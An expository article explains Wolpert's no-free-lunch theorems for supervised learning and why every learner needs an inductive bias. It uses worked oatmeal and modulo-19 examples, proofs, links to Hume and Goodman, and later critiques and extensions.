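# No-free-lunch theorems and why every learner needs an inductive bias

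## Why can data alone not settle what a learner predicts on new cases?

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert set out in a series of papers in the 1990s, are mathematical results about machine learning, in which programs make predictions from examples. They apply to supervised learning, where every example pairs an input with its correct label, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it. Wolpert proved that, averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs, all learning methods do equally well on inputs they have not seen. So when a method predicts new cases well, its success depends partly on assumptions built into the method as well as on the examples. Researchers call these assumptions its inductive bias.

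Behind the theorems lies a fact about counting that needs little more than school arithmetic.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces the setting with an example about oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are 2³ = 8 possible bowls. The target function is the true rule, unknown to the learner, that assigns a label to each input, in this case "tasty" or "not tasty" to each bowl. With eight bowls to label, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions. The training set consists of the inputs whose labels the learner is given. A learner is any rule that takes labelled examples and returns predictions for all inputs, which includes both a neural network and a rule that predicts "tasty" whatever the examples were.

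Suppose the training set covers six of the eight bowls, none of them tasty. Only four of the 256 target functions agree with those six labels, one for each way of labeling the two unseen bowls. Suppose the learner predicts "not tasty" for one unseen bowl and "tasty" for the other. Its off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs outside the training data, is 0 if one of the four functions is the true one, 1/2 for two of them and 1 for the last. Any other pair of predictions produces the same four error rates, attached to different functions. Every pair therefore has an average error of 1/2 over the four functions, the same as random guessing.

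### The counting fact

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general version. Suppose there are n inputs and k labels, and the learner sees the labels of m < n inputs.

A function is a choice of one label for each input, so there are kⁿ functions in all. The training set fixes m of those choices and leaves n−m free. Therefore kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Next take any unseen input and any label, and ask how many of the fitting functions give that label to that input. The requirement fixes one more choice, which leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions. Divide this by kⁿ⁻ᵐ and the share is 1/k, whichever input and whichever label one picked. That is the whole proof. (With the oatmeal, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 6: four functions fit, and two of the four call any given unseen bowl tasty.)

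The learner receives the same data under all kⁿ⁻ᵐ of these functions, so it cannot tell them apart. Whatever method it uses, its prediction at an unseen input is right for one in k of them. More data does not change this proportion. Each new observation divides the number of fitting functions by k, but those that remain are still split equally among the k labels at every unseen input. A learner that has seen all but one of a million inputs still has k functions to choose from, one for each possible label of the last input.

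### Nineteen inputs and two rules

With oatmeal few people have strong intuitions about the answer. Ebtekar and colleagues chose an example where nearly everyone does. Inputs and labels are both whole numbers from 0 to 18, and all arithmetic is modulo 19: after each calculation one divides by 19 and keeps the remainder. The learner makes three observations:

f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8, f(11) = 11.

The observations do not determine f(0). By the counting fact, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit them, and for each of the nineteen possible values of f(0), 19¹⁵ of those functions (about 15 quintillion) give that value. The obvious guess, 0, comes from the rule f(x) = x, which is only one of the functions that fit.

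One of the rivals is

f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11).

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the formula reduces to x at those inputs and fits the data perfectly. Expanding the formula modulo 19 gives x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which predicts f(0) = 9. Since 19 is prime, the product is zero nowhere else, so the two rules disagree on all sixteen unseen inputs. A learner that picks the wrong one has an off-training-set error of 100%.

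Belonging to a small family does not favour f(x) = x over its rival, because both belong to families of 361 functions. In this arithmetic there are 19² = 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀, and just as many cubics that begin with x³ − 4x² and leave only the last two coefficients open. Family size would favour the line if the rival were instead grouped with all 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. With so many polynomials, some will fit three points by luck, and a lucky fit gives no reason to trust the next prediction. Statisticians call this overfitting.

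| Functions the learner may choose from | How many | How many fit the three observations | Prediction for f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 19¹⁹ | 19¹⁶ | every label, equally often |
| Polynomials of degree three or less | 130,321 | 19 | every label, once each |
| Straight lines a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| Cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 9 |

In the second row, limiting the learner to polynomials of degree three or less rules out nearly every function but leaves the prediction at 0 completely open. The nineteen remaining functions are x + c(x−4)(x−8)(x−11) for c from 0 to 18, and their values at 0 include all nineteen labels. Only a much tighter restriction produces a definite prediction, and that prediction depends on which restriction one chooses.

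Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built the family in the last row from a function they had already fitted to the data, which most readers will feel is cheating. They answer that this objection concerns how someone chose the family, and the three observations contain no information about that. If the true function is the straight line, choosing from the lines works well and choosing from the special cubics works badly. The reverse holds if the true function is the cubic. Most people surely favor the line because it is simpler, but that preference for simplicity does not come from the data.

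### Why an even spread of belief teaches nothing

The learner needs a prior to assign probabilities to functions, because counting them does not provide any. A prior is a probability distribution over target functions, held before any data is seen. Bayes' rule updates it by multiplying the probability of each function by the probability that the function gives to the observed labels, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. When the labels contain no noise, the probability of any function that contradicts an observation drops to zero, and the other functions keep their relative probabilities.

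Someone who wants to avoid all assumptions might give each of the kⁿ functions the same prior probability. After m observations, the kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions that match the data are still equally probable. Of these, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ assign any given label to a particular unseen input, so the probability of that label is 1/k, the same as before the data. In the example with nineteen numbers, the probability that f(0) = 0 is 1/19 before the first observation, after the third, and after the eighteenth, when 0 is the only input left.

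A uniform prior over functions treats each label as a separate roll of a fair die, so the labels already seen give no information about the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore describe the uniform distribution as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. This is quite a strong assumption, even though the distribution looks neutral.

Much also depends on what the prior is uniform over. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls and gave every proportion the same prior probability. After w white balls in N draws, the probability that the next ball is white is (w+1)/(N+2). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* works through the case of 90 white balls in 100 draws, for which the formula gives 91/102, or about 0.89. Laplace's learner does learn from the draws, but its prior is not uniform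 over sequences and favors matching draws before any ball is drawn. For two draws, it gives probability 1/3 to white-white, 1/3 to black-black, and 1/6 to each of the mixed orders, whereas a uniform prior over sequences would give 1/4 to each.

Testing against held-out labels does not remove the need for an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who picks a random function that fits the training data, checks it against held-out labels, and repeats until one passes. With two held-out labels in the nineteen-number example, this takes 361 tries on average. The function that passes fits the three training observations and the two held-out ones, but its predictions on the other fourteen inputs are still random.

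### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

David Hume raised this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and again more briefly in 1748. He asked what justifies expecting bread that has always nourished us to nourish us next time. He argued that all such inferences rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish this principle, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. Hume thought that custom, or habit, makes us expect the future to be like the past.

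The counting fact makes Hume's point about pure reasoning exact. For every unseen input and every label, some function fits all the data and assigns that label, so no prediction about a new case contradicts what the learner has seen. The fact also challenges a reply to Hume from the philosopher Roger White. White suggests that induction might fail only under very special arrangements of the world, which would be a small fraction of all the possibilities, so someone who spreads belief evenly over the possibilities could reasonably expect induction to work. When one counts functions, however, failures are exactly as common as successes with two labels, and eighteen times as common with nineteen.

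In 1955, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem by inventing the word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same pattern of inference therefore leads to the conclusions that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue, which conflict about emeralds first examined after t.

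Goodman argued that whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on the language one starts with. This was his reply to the obvious objection that "grue" has a date in its definition and "green" does not. He used a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise".

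The same trick works on the nineteen numbers. Replace the label y with z = y − (x−4)(x−8)(x−11). At the three observed inputs z equals y, so the records are the same in either notation. But the cubic that also fits them becomes z = x, and the straight line becomes a cubic. Anyone who prefers the line because its formula is short has therefore already chosen to write the labels as y.

Goodman's solution was that people project "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. This seems to describe correctly what people do, but it gives no reason to think that the habit will succeed. Goodman did not claim to give such a reason, and he thought it was a mistake to demand one.

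### What Mitchell called bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the idea its name in machine learning. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins. Inductive bias in this sense makes a learner choose one prediction over another when the training data allows both. Lecture notes by Riddle (1999) define it more formally as a minimal set of assertions from which, together with the training data, all the learner's predictions follow. If we add the assertion that the target function is a straight line to the three observations above, f(0) = 0 follows by logic, and the only uncertainty is whether that assertion is true.

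Inductive bias differs from both statistical bias and prejudice. In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the gap between its average over many repeated samples and the true value. The share of white balls in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the urn, but anyone who uses it to predict the next draw still assumes that the next draw will be like the others, and that assumption is an inductive bias. In everyday speech, bias means prejudice, as when a hiring program marks down applicants from one ethnic group. A program can pick up such prejudice from its training data, whereas inductive bias by definition does not come from the data. Inductive bias is also not a flaw, because without one you cannot draw any conclusion from the data, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Inductive bias* points out.

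Inductive bias comes in two forms. A restriction bias rules some functions out altogether, which in terms of priors means giving them probability zero. The learner that considers only straight lines has this kind of bias. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, warned that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe a new concept, and therefore unable to learn it. They proposed that the program should extend its own language as it went along. A preference bias, also called a soft bias, keeps every function available but ranks them, giving them all some prior probability but not the same amount.

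Suppose one learner can choose only straight lines on the nineteen numbers, while another chooses the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data. The second learner rules nothing out, because every function on these numbers equals some polynomial of degree 18 or less. After the three observations, both predict f(0) = 0. If the fourth observation is f(0) = 9, no straight line fits all four, so the first learner has no function left to choose. The second switches to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, the only polynomial of degree three or less through all four points. If that is the target function, the second learner now predicts the value at every remaining input correctly.

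The lowest-degree rule can still fail despite this flexibility. Ebtekar and colleagues mention another function that most people would call simple, which gives 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest. If the lowest-degree learner is given the same three inputs as before, now with the labels 0, 0 and 10, it picks the quadratic 5(x−4)(x−8), which fits all three observations but is wrong on all sixteen other inputs.

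## What did Wolpert prove, and how does the proof work?

Among the functions that fit the data, every label is equally common at an unseen input. Wolpert's theorems extend this counting fact about single predictions to the average error of any learner, whether it trains a neural network or guesses at random.

Wolpert had early versions in print by 1992, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, but Schaffer (1994) made the idea widely known with *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*. Building on a preprint of Wolpert's main paper, Schaffer proved that better-than-guessing performance in some learning situations always comes with an equal amount of worse-than-guessing performance in others. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) then stated that for any two learners, A and B, there are "as many" targets on which A has the lower expected off-training-set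 error as targets on which B does. He put "as many" in quotation marks and added "loosely speaking", and the claim needs both qualifications. He credits the name "no-free-lunch theorems" to the computer scientist D. Haussler.

### The notation

Take the eight bowls of oatmeal again, and suppose that the learner has tasted five of them, four tasty and one not. Three bowls remain, so 2³ = 8 target functions fit the data, one for each way of completing the labels. Wolpert's symbols for such a problem are these:

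- f is the target function.
- d is the training set, here the five tasted bowls with their labels, and m is the number of examples in it, here 5.
- h is the hypothesis, meaning the function that the learner returns after seeing d.
- C is the off-training-set error of h when the target is f, and c is any particular value of it. With three untasted bowls, c can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.
- P(h | d) is the probability that the learner returns h when it receives d.
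- P(f) is the prior probability of a target, and P(f | d) is its posterior probability, after the data.

E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability, and anything after the vertical bar is held fixed. So E(C | d) is the expected error for a particular training set.

P(h | d) completely describes the learner. A learner that always returns the same function for the same data gives that function probability 1, and one that guesses at random spreads the probability over many functions. The notation also covers learners that aren't sensible, including ones whose hypotheses don't fit the data.

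In Wolpert's framework, P(f) is the true distribution from which the world produces targets, whereas for most Bayesians a prior expresses somebody's beliefs. The learner's beliefs, if it has any, appear only in P(h | d). Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this an idiosyncratic picture of Bayesian statistics, but it has the clear advantage of allowing for a learner whose assumptions are wrong.

### Expected error as an inner product

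To find the expected error for a given training set, take every pair of a target f and a hypothesis h, multiply the error C(f, h, d) by the probability of that pair, and add up the results. The learner sees d and has no other information about f. Given d, then, its choice of h is independent of f, and the probability of the pair is P(h | d) times P(f | d). This gives

E(C | d) = Σ P(h | d) · P(f | d) · C(f, h, d), summed over all h and all f.

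Mathematicians call a sum of this kind an inner product. The simplest example is the total on a shopping bill, which is the sum of each quantity times its price. Here the first list, P(h | d), depends only on the learner, and the second, P(f | d), depends only on the world. The errors C(f, h, d) weight each pairing of a hypothesis h with a target f.

Suppose one learner follows the majority rule, which gives every untasted bowl whichever label was more common among the tasted ones. After four tasty bowls and one bad one, it predicts "tasty" for the remaining three. A second learner follows the minority rule and predicts "not tasty" for all three. Suppose also that, given these five labels, the remaining bowls are all tasty with probability 0.9 and all bad with probability 0.1. The majority rule then has an expected error of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the minority rule has an expected error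 of 0.9. If the two probabilities are swapped, the two errors swap as well.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes this as how well the learner is "aligned" with the true posterior. The idea goes back to his earlier paper *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, where he proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify any correlation between fitting a training set and predicting well outside it. Anyone who trains a neural network by fitting it to examples is therefore assuming something about the physical universe, usually without stating it.

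Under zero-one loss, which counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, exchanging f and h in the formula leaves the error unchanged. A learner that guesses uniformly at random among k labels is wrong at any input with probability 1 − 1/k. Its expected error is therefore the same for every target, and hence for every posterior. The no-free-lunch theorem applies the same argument with a random target instead of a random learner, so the expected error is the same for every learner.

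### The proof for zero-one loss

Suppose there are n inputs and k labels, the m examples all have different inputs, the labels contain no noise, and each of the kⁿ targets has the same prior probability.

1. The error C is an average over the n−m unseen inputs. The expected error is therefore the average, over those inputs, of the probability of a wrong label, and it is enough to find this probability for a single unseen input q.
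2. Suppose that the learner returns h. It is wrong at q unless f(q) = h(q). After the data, the kⁿ⁻ᵐ targets that fit d are equally probable, and by the counting fact one in k of them gives q the label h(q). So the probability of a wrong label is 1 − 1/k.
3. This number is the same for every h. Averaging it over the hypotheses that the learner might return, with the weights P(h | d), leaves it unchanged, because the weights add up to 1.
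4. It is also the same for every unseen input, so averaging over the inputs leaves it unchanged too. Therefore E(C | d) = 1 − 1/k.

The expected error is 1/2 with two labels and 18/19 with nineteen. The learner appears in the calculation only through P(h | d), which drops out at the third step.

Several of the assumptions only keep the proof short. Some unseen inputs can count for more than others, for example if the cook serves hot bowls far more often than cold ones, because weighting equal numbers differently doesn't change their average. The labels in d can also contain noise, as long as they depend on the target only through its values at the inputs in d, a condition Wolpert calls "vertical". A taster who sometimes writes down the wrong label satisfies this condition, since those mistakes give no information about the untasted bowls. The assumption of zero-one loss matters more. The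 proof requires every prediction to have the same list of possible losses as the true label varies. Wolpert calls this property homogeneity, and some common measures of error lack it.

### The eight completions

The oatmeal example is small enough to check by hand. Write T for tasty and N for not tasty.

| Labels of the three untasted bowls | Number of completions | Majority rule gets right | Minority rule gets right |
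|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| TTN, TNT, NTT | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| TNN, NTN, NNT | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Each rule gets no labels right on one of the completions, one right on three, two right on three, and all three right on one. The same is true of a learner that predicts T, N and T, or any other combination, because for any set of bowls, exactly one completion makes the learner right on those bowls and wrong on the rest.

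The learners therefore have not only the same average error but also the same chance of a perfect score and the same chance of a complete failure, so the majority rule is no safer than the others. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, states this stronger form of the theorem, in which the whole distribution of errors, summed over all targets, is the same for every learner. This depends on the learner making definite predictions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that if a learner may answer "70% likely to be tasty" and its error is the probability it gave to the wrong label, a more cautious learner has fewer very good and very bad scores. Its average error is still 1/2.

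The result holds even when the learner can correct itself between predictions, as an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald shows. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing how the previous days turned out. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners, because a learner needs a prediction for each of seven possible pasts (no days yet, two pasts of one day and four of two days). Each learner makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in the last.

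Suppose the learner's results over three days are hit, miss, hit. Its first prediction was right, so that prediction gives the first day's outcome. That outcome determines the learner's second prediction, which was wrong, so the second day's outcome was the opposite of what it predicted. The third day's outcome follows in the same way. The same reasoning applies to all eight sequences of hits and misses, so each belongs to exactly one history, however the learner reacts to its mistakes.

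### Fixing the data, or only its size

The proof above holds the training set fixed and uses a uniform prior. Wolpert also proved the result for other quantities. Martin Sewell's web page *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists four measures on which all learners are equal on average: E(C | d), E(C | m), E(C | f, d) and E(C | f, m).

E(C | d) is the relevant quantity for someone who already has the data and must now predict, but it requires a prior over targets. E(C | m) is for someone who knows how many examples to expect but has not yet seen them. Under the uniform prior, the result for E(C | m) follows from the result for E(C | d), because if the expected error is 1 − 1/k for every training set, the average over training sets is also 1 − 1/k.

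The quantity E(C | f, d) also fixes the target, and for most learners nothing random remains. Each row of the oatmeal table gives its value for some of the targets. Averaging over the eight completions is ordinary arithmetic, so this version needs no prior, and someone who thinks it makes no sense to assign probabilities to target functions can still accept it.

E(C | f, m) is the quantity that non-Bayesian statisticians and learning theorists usually study. They imagine one true target, fixed but unknown, and ask how well the learner does on average over all the training sets of size m that this target might produce:

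E(C | f, m) = Σ P(h | d) · P(d | f, m) · C(f, h, d), summed over all h and all d.

The uniform average of this quantity over all kⁿ targets is again 1 − 1/k. To prove this, we fix the m training inputs before looking at any labels, and group together the targets that agree on those inputs. Every target in a group produces the same training set, so the learner behaves the same way for all of them, and the group contains every possible completion of that training set. By the earlier result, the learner's average error over the group is 1 − 1/k. This holds for every group and every choice of m inputs, so the overall average is also 1 − 1/k. In the oatmeal example, there are 56 ways to choose the five bowls, and each sorts the 256 targets into 32 groups of eight.

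This version covers any way a learner might use its data. The learner may follow the majority after one training set and the minority after another, or switch to a different kind of model when it sees a particular pattern, but its average performance over targets stays the same.

### What "as many" targets means

People often sum up the theorem by saying that any learner beats any other on exactly as many targets as it loses, which is correct for a fixed training set. To prove it, we take any completion of the data and look at the unseen inputs where learners A and B disagree. Wherever the target has one learner's label, we swap it for the other's. This gives another completion, on which A scores what B scored before and B scores what A scored. Swapping again restores the original, so the completions on which A wins pair off with those on which B wins, and there are equally many of each.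 In the oatmeal table, each rule wins on four completions.

The proof fails once one averages over training sets, because the swap depends on what A and B predict, which depends on the data they received. A swap that works for one training set changes labels in another, and the learners may then predict something else. Only the equality of the two averages remains certain.

The oatmeal example shows how large the difference can be. Let every choice of five bowls be equally likely, and calculate E(C | f, m) for both rules on each of the 256 targets. Only the number of tasty bowls matters:

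| Tasty bowls among the eight | Number of targets | Error of the majority rule | Error of the minority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 31/56 | 25/56 |
| 4 | 70 | 5/7 | 2/7 |

The majority rule has the lower error on 74 targets and the minority rule on 182, but both have an average error of exactly 1/2. The theorem is about this average, not the number of targets on which each rule does better. The majority rule is better by a lot on its 74 targets and usually worse by a little on the other 182. The differences in error add up to 42 in each direction, so they cancel.

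In the last row, where half the bowls are tasty, the majority rule does worse than guessing, whichever five bowls it tastes. This is because the more common kind in the sample is always the less common kind among the remaining three. For example, if three of the five are tasty, only one of the remaining three is.

Wolpert knows about this, which is why he puts "as many" in quotation marks. His 1996 paper says the situations are "appropriately weighted", and in 2020 he specified that the targets are weighted by performance. In 2021 he described a case where one learner does vastly better on a few targets and another does slightly better on many. But he sometimes drops the qualification, as when he writes that one method beats another "as often as the reverse", and people tend to repeat this simpler version.

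### Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation

Wolpert applies his theorem to cross-validation, a standard method for choosing among learners. A practitioner with several candidate learners hides part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest, and checks its predictions against the hidden labels. After repeating this with different parts hidden, the practitioner picks the candidate with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but picks the candidate with the most errors. By Wolpert's theorem, the two methods have the same average off-training-set error.

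In the proof, Wolpert imagines two scientists who choose from the same fixed list of learners, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Because the list never changes, each scientist follows a fixed rule that turns a training set into predictions. The theorem applies to any such rule, however complicated, so each scientist counts as a learner.

Suppose the candidates are the majority rule and the minority rule, and the data are the same five bowls as before, four tasty and one bad. Cross-validation hides one bowl at a time and predicts it from the other four. When the hidden bowl is tasty, the other four are three tasty and one bad, so the majority rule is right. When the hidden bowl is the bad one, the majority rule is wrong. It makes one error in five, and the minority rule makes four. Cross-validation therefore picks the majority rule and predicts that the three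 untasted bowls are tasty. Anti-cross-validation picks the minority rule and predicts that they are bad, which is right about all three if they do turn out to be bad. Over the eight completions, these predictions score exactly as they did in the first table.

Wolpert uses the same pair of candidates to show when cross-validation works well. If the target is certain to be constant, so that either every bowl is tasty or none is, cross-validation always picks the majority rule and never makes an error, while anti-cross-validation is always wrong. Anti-cross-validation's error of 1 on those two targets must be offset by other targets on which it does better than guessing.

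Hardly any scientist would accept anti-cross-validation, and Wolpert does not recommend it. He points out that testing theories on unseen data is close to a definition of the scientific method, and he admits that it is difficult to construct realistic targets on which anti-cross-validation wins. But he complains that nobody has formalized the assumption that makes cross-validation reasonable, which would have to connect the list of candidates with the distribution of targets. He observes that nobody debates the prior implicit in testing on held-out data, although researchers argue at length over whether to prefer smooth functions or models with few parameters.

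*No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation* (Zhu and Rohwer, 1996) uses numerical examples to argue that the limitation matters in practice. *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation* (Goutte, 1997) replies that a stricter form of cross-validation gives the expected results on simple examples. This reply is compatible with the theorem, which restricts only average performance over all problems and allows cross-validation to work well on any particular one. Learning theorists have a better defence of cross-validation, with guarantees about how well it performs relative to the candidates it chooses among, but these don't guarantee that any of the candidates will predict well.

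The same reasoning applies to track records. Wolpert considers two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design methods for solving problems. Each input is a problem, and its label records whether Smith's method beat Jones's. The majority rule predicts that Smith, who has usually won so far, will keep winning. The minority rule predicts that Jones will start winning. Averaged over all possible targets, the two predictions do equally well, even if Jones's method for every problem is to try solutions at random.

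### Averaging over priors

Wolpert proved another theorem in which he averages over priors instead of targets. He uses it to answer the natural objection that a uniform average over targets is irrelevant because the real world does not pick targets uniformly.

With eight bowls, a prior is a list of 256 probabilities that add up to 1. Under a given prior the expected error of a learner is

E(C | m) = Σ P(f) · E(C | f, m), summed over all f.

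The next step is to average this formula over all possible priors, weighting them equally. Only P(f) changes from one prior to the next, so we just need the average value of P(f) for each target. The set of all priors is symmetric across targets, so this average is the same for all 256 of them. Since the probabilities in every prior add up to 1, the average must be 1/256. The average over priors therefore equals the uniform average over targets, which is 1/2 for every learner. Wolpert writes out the proof for the optimization version of the theorem, and the same steps work here.

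It follows that if one learner does better than another under some set of priors, it does correspondingly worse under the rest. Wolpert takes this to show that merely denying the uniform prior does nothing to justify one learner over another. The denial rules out only that prior and leaves all the others, including those that favour the minority rule. To defend a particular learner, one has to say how the world departs from uniformity.

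### A tool for comparing learners

Wolpert says he does not believe that targets are uniformly distributed in the real world. In 2020 he wrote that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution, which he uses "as a tool" to compare learners and to prove results about non-uniform distributions. When the philosopher Gerhard Schurz suggested that Wolpert seemed to treat the uniform prior as privileged, Wolpert replied in 2021 that this was "simply wrong". He considers it a category error to read any belief about the world into the theorems. In his view, they separate what a learner can guarantee by itself from what depends on the distribution of targets.

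This is a fair description of the mathematics. We can check that the majority and minority rules have the same total error over the 256 targets without assuming that the targets are equally likely.

Wolpert may not always have kept to this modest reading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a passage from the 1996 paper in which he argues that uniform distributions over targets are "the average case (!)" and not a pathological one, and that the burden is on the user of a learner to show that the true prior favours that learner. The two object that averaging over priors only moves the problem up a level, because someone who asks why all targets should count equally can also ask why all priors should. The proof supports their objection, because averaging over priors gives the uniform prior back. The second theorem is therefore the first in another form, and cannot be independent evidence that the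 uniform case is typical.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also question whether a true distribution over targets exists. Wolpert has suggested that a sufficiently competent physicist could in principle calculate one from the laws of physics and the boundary conditions of the universe. They see little reason to believe that an objective chance process generates learning problems, and less reason to believe that it would do so uniformly. Rao and colleagues made an earlier criticism in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995). They accepted Schaffer's law but held that its unweighted sum over targets is relevant only in a uniformly random universe, and they proposed weighting each target by its probability instead.

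These objections count against the slogan that all learners are equivalent, because it depends on a reason to care about the uniform average, and Wolpert's tool reading does not supply one. His other conclusion, that no one can justify a learner without assuming something about the targets, does not require such a reason. If a learner's errors average 1/2 over all targets, then on at least one target its expected error is 1/2 or more. A learner that ignores its data and always returns that target has an error of 0 there. So for every learner there is some problem on which it does no better than guessing while another learner makes no errors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the lesson of Wolpert's results is this weaker statement, that no universal learner exists.

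## What changes when an assumption of the theorem is dropped?

Wolpert's result that all learners perform equally well depends on which errors count, the penalty for each error, the weight given to each target, and the choice to compare averages. Changing any of these can make one learner better than another, but most of the changes do not help a learner predict the label of an input it has not seen.

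### Counting the inputs already seen

Suppose a diner has tasted five of the eight bowls of oatmeal, and the next bowl is equally likely to be any of the eight. A memorizer repeats the labels it has seen and guesses the rest. Averaged over all 256 targets, it is always right about the five tasted bowls and right half the time about the other three, so its accuracy is 5/8 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 13/16. A learner that tosses a coin for every bowl, including the tasted ones, has an accuracy of 1/2.

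The memorizer's whole advantage comes from the five tasted bowls. Any learner that repeats the known labels scores 13/16 on average, whether it predicts the others by the majority rule or the minority rule. Wolpert leaves out the seen inputs because people usually don't want to measure how well a learner reproduces its training set.

Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, objects that error on inputs outside the training set is not what people normally mean by generalization error. Those inputs change with the training set, so the learner faces a different test distribution each time. Baxter compares this to an adversary who chooses the test after looking at the training data. If we fix one test distribution in advance, the theorem requires that distribution to exclude every input that could have appeared in training. Baxter likens that to training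 a network on handwritten characters and testing it on faces.

Comparing off-training-set error to a test chosen by an adversary is misleading, because nobody picks out hard cases. The test can draw inputs with the same frequencies as the training data, as long as it leaves out inputs already seen in training. Baxter also accepts that the measure is reasonable for a single training set, and someone who already has their data only needs it for that one set.

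Baxter argues that the theorem's negative conclusion fails even in a very large input space, where repeats are rare, because they are still possible. The exact equality does fail, but the difference can be tiny. With two labels and n equally common inputs, of which the learner has seen m, a memorizer's average accuracy is 1/2 + m/(2n). If each input has 30 yes-or-no features, n is about a billion, and a thousand examples raise the accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.5000005.

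### When a few inputs keep coming back

Memorizing is worth much more if a few inputs make up most of the data. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, measure this with Rényi entropy. For a distribution Q over inputs and a number α ≥ 0 other than 1, it is

H_α(Q) = ln(Σ Q(x)^α) / (1 − α), summed over all inputs x with Q(x) > 0.

At α = 1, where this formula would divide by zero, the definition uses the Shannon entropy, Σ Q(x) ln(1/Q(x)). The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective number of inputs. If the cook serves all eight bowls equally often, this number is 8 for every α. If the cook serves one bowl half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, it is 3 at α = 0 and about 2.8 at α = 1.

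Suzuki and Wang start from a textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem that concerns the worst case and measures error on seen inputs as well as unseen ones. Suppose that there are two labels, all inputs are equally common, and the learner has seen at most half of them. By the counting fact, its error on unseen inputs is 1/2 when averaged over all targets, so its average error on all inputs is at least 1/4. Its error must therefore be at least 1/4 on some target. Critics reply that real inputs are never spread so evenly.

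Suzuki and Wang therefore ask what happens if the effective number of inputs is at most 2n₀, for some whole number n₀. They prove that n₀ examples are still too few in the worst case. For every learner, some target and some input distribution within this limit produce an expected error of at least 1/4. The proof assigns equal probability to 2n₀ inputs and zero to the rest, then applies the older theorem. So the worst case is still a uniform distribution, but over fewer inputs. The entropy here depends only on how often each input occurs, not on which targets are probable.

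Suzuki and Wang also prove a guarantee in the other direction. Once the number of examples is far enough above the effective number of inputs, a learner that ignores the order of its examples is unlikely to do much worse on new draws than on its training data, however large its model class. The guarantee covers all functions, even those whose values at different inputs are unrelated, so it must come from repeated inputs. With that much data, most new draws are inputs the learner has already seen. Suzuki and Wang admit that they cannot use the result to explain why large models succeed in practice, because estimating the entropy reliably would take at least as much data as the learning itself.

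### Changing the cost of an error

Zero-one loss charges the same for every wrong label. Suppose instead that the labels are 0 for "not tasty" and 1 for "tasty", that a learner may answer with any number p from 0 to 1, and that it pays the squared difference between its answer and the label. If the two labels are equally common, the average cost is

(p² + (1 − p)²) / 2 = 1/4 + (p − 1/2)².

Under squared loss, always answering 1/2 gives a loss of 1/4, while answering 0 or 1 gives a loss of 1/2 on average. The earlier proof fails here because it assumes that every answer has the same list of possible losses. The answer 1 has a loss of either 0 or 1, depending on the true label, but the answer 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 for both labels.

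Definite answers can also differ in average loss. Suppose the labels are the integers from 0 to 18 and the loss is the squared difference between answer and label. Averaged over all nineteen labels, the loss is 30 for always answering 9 and 111 for always answering 0.

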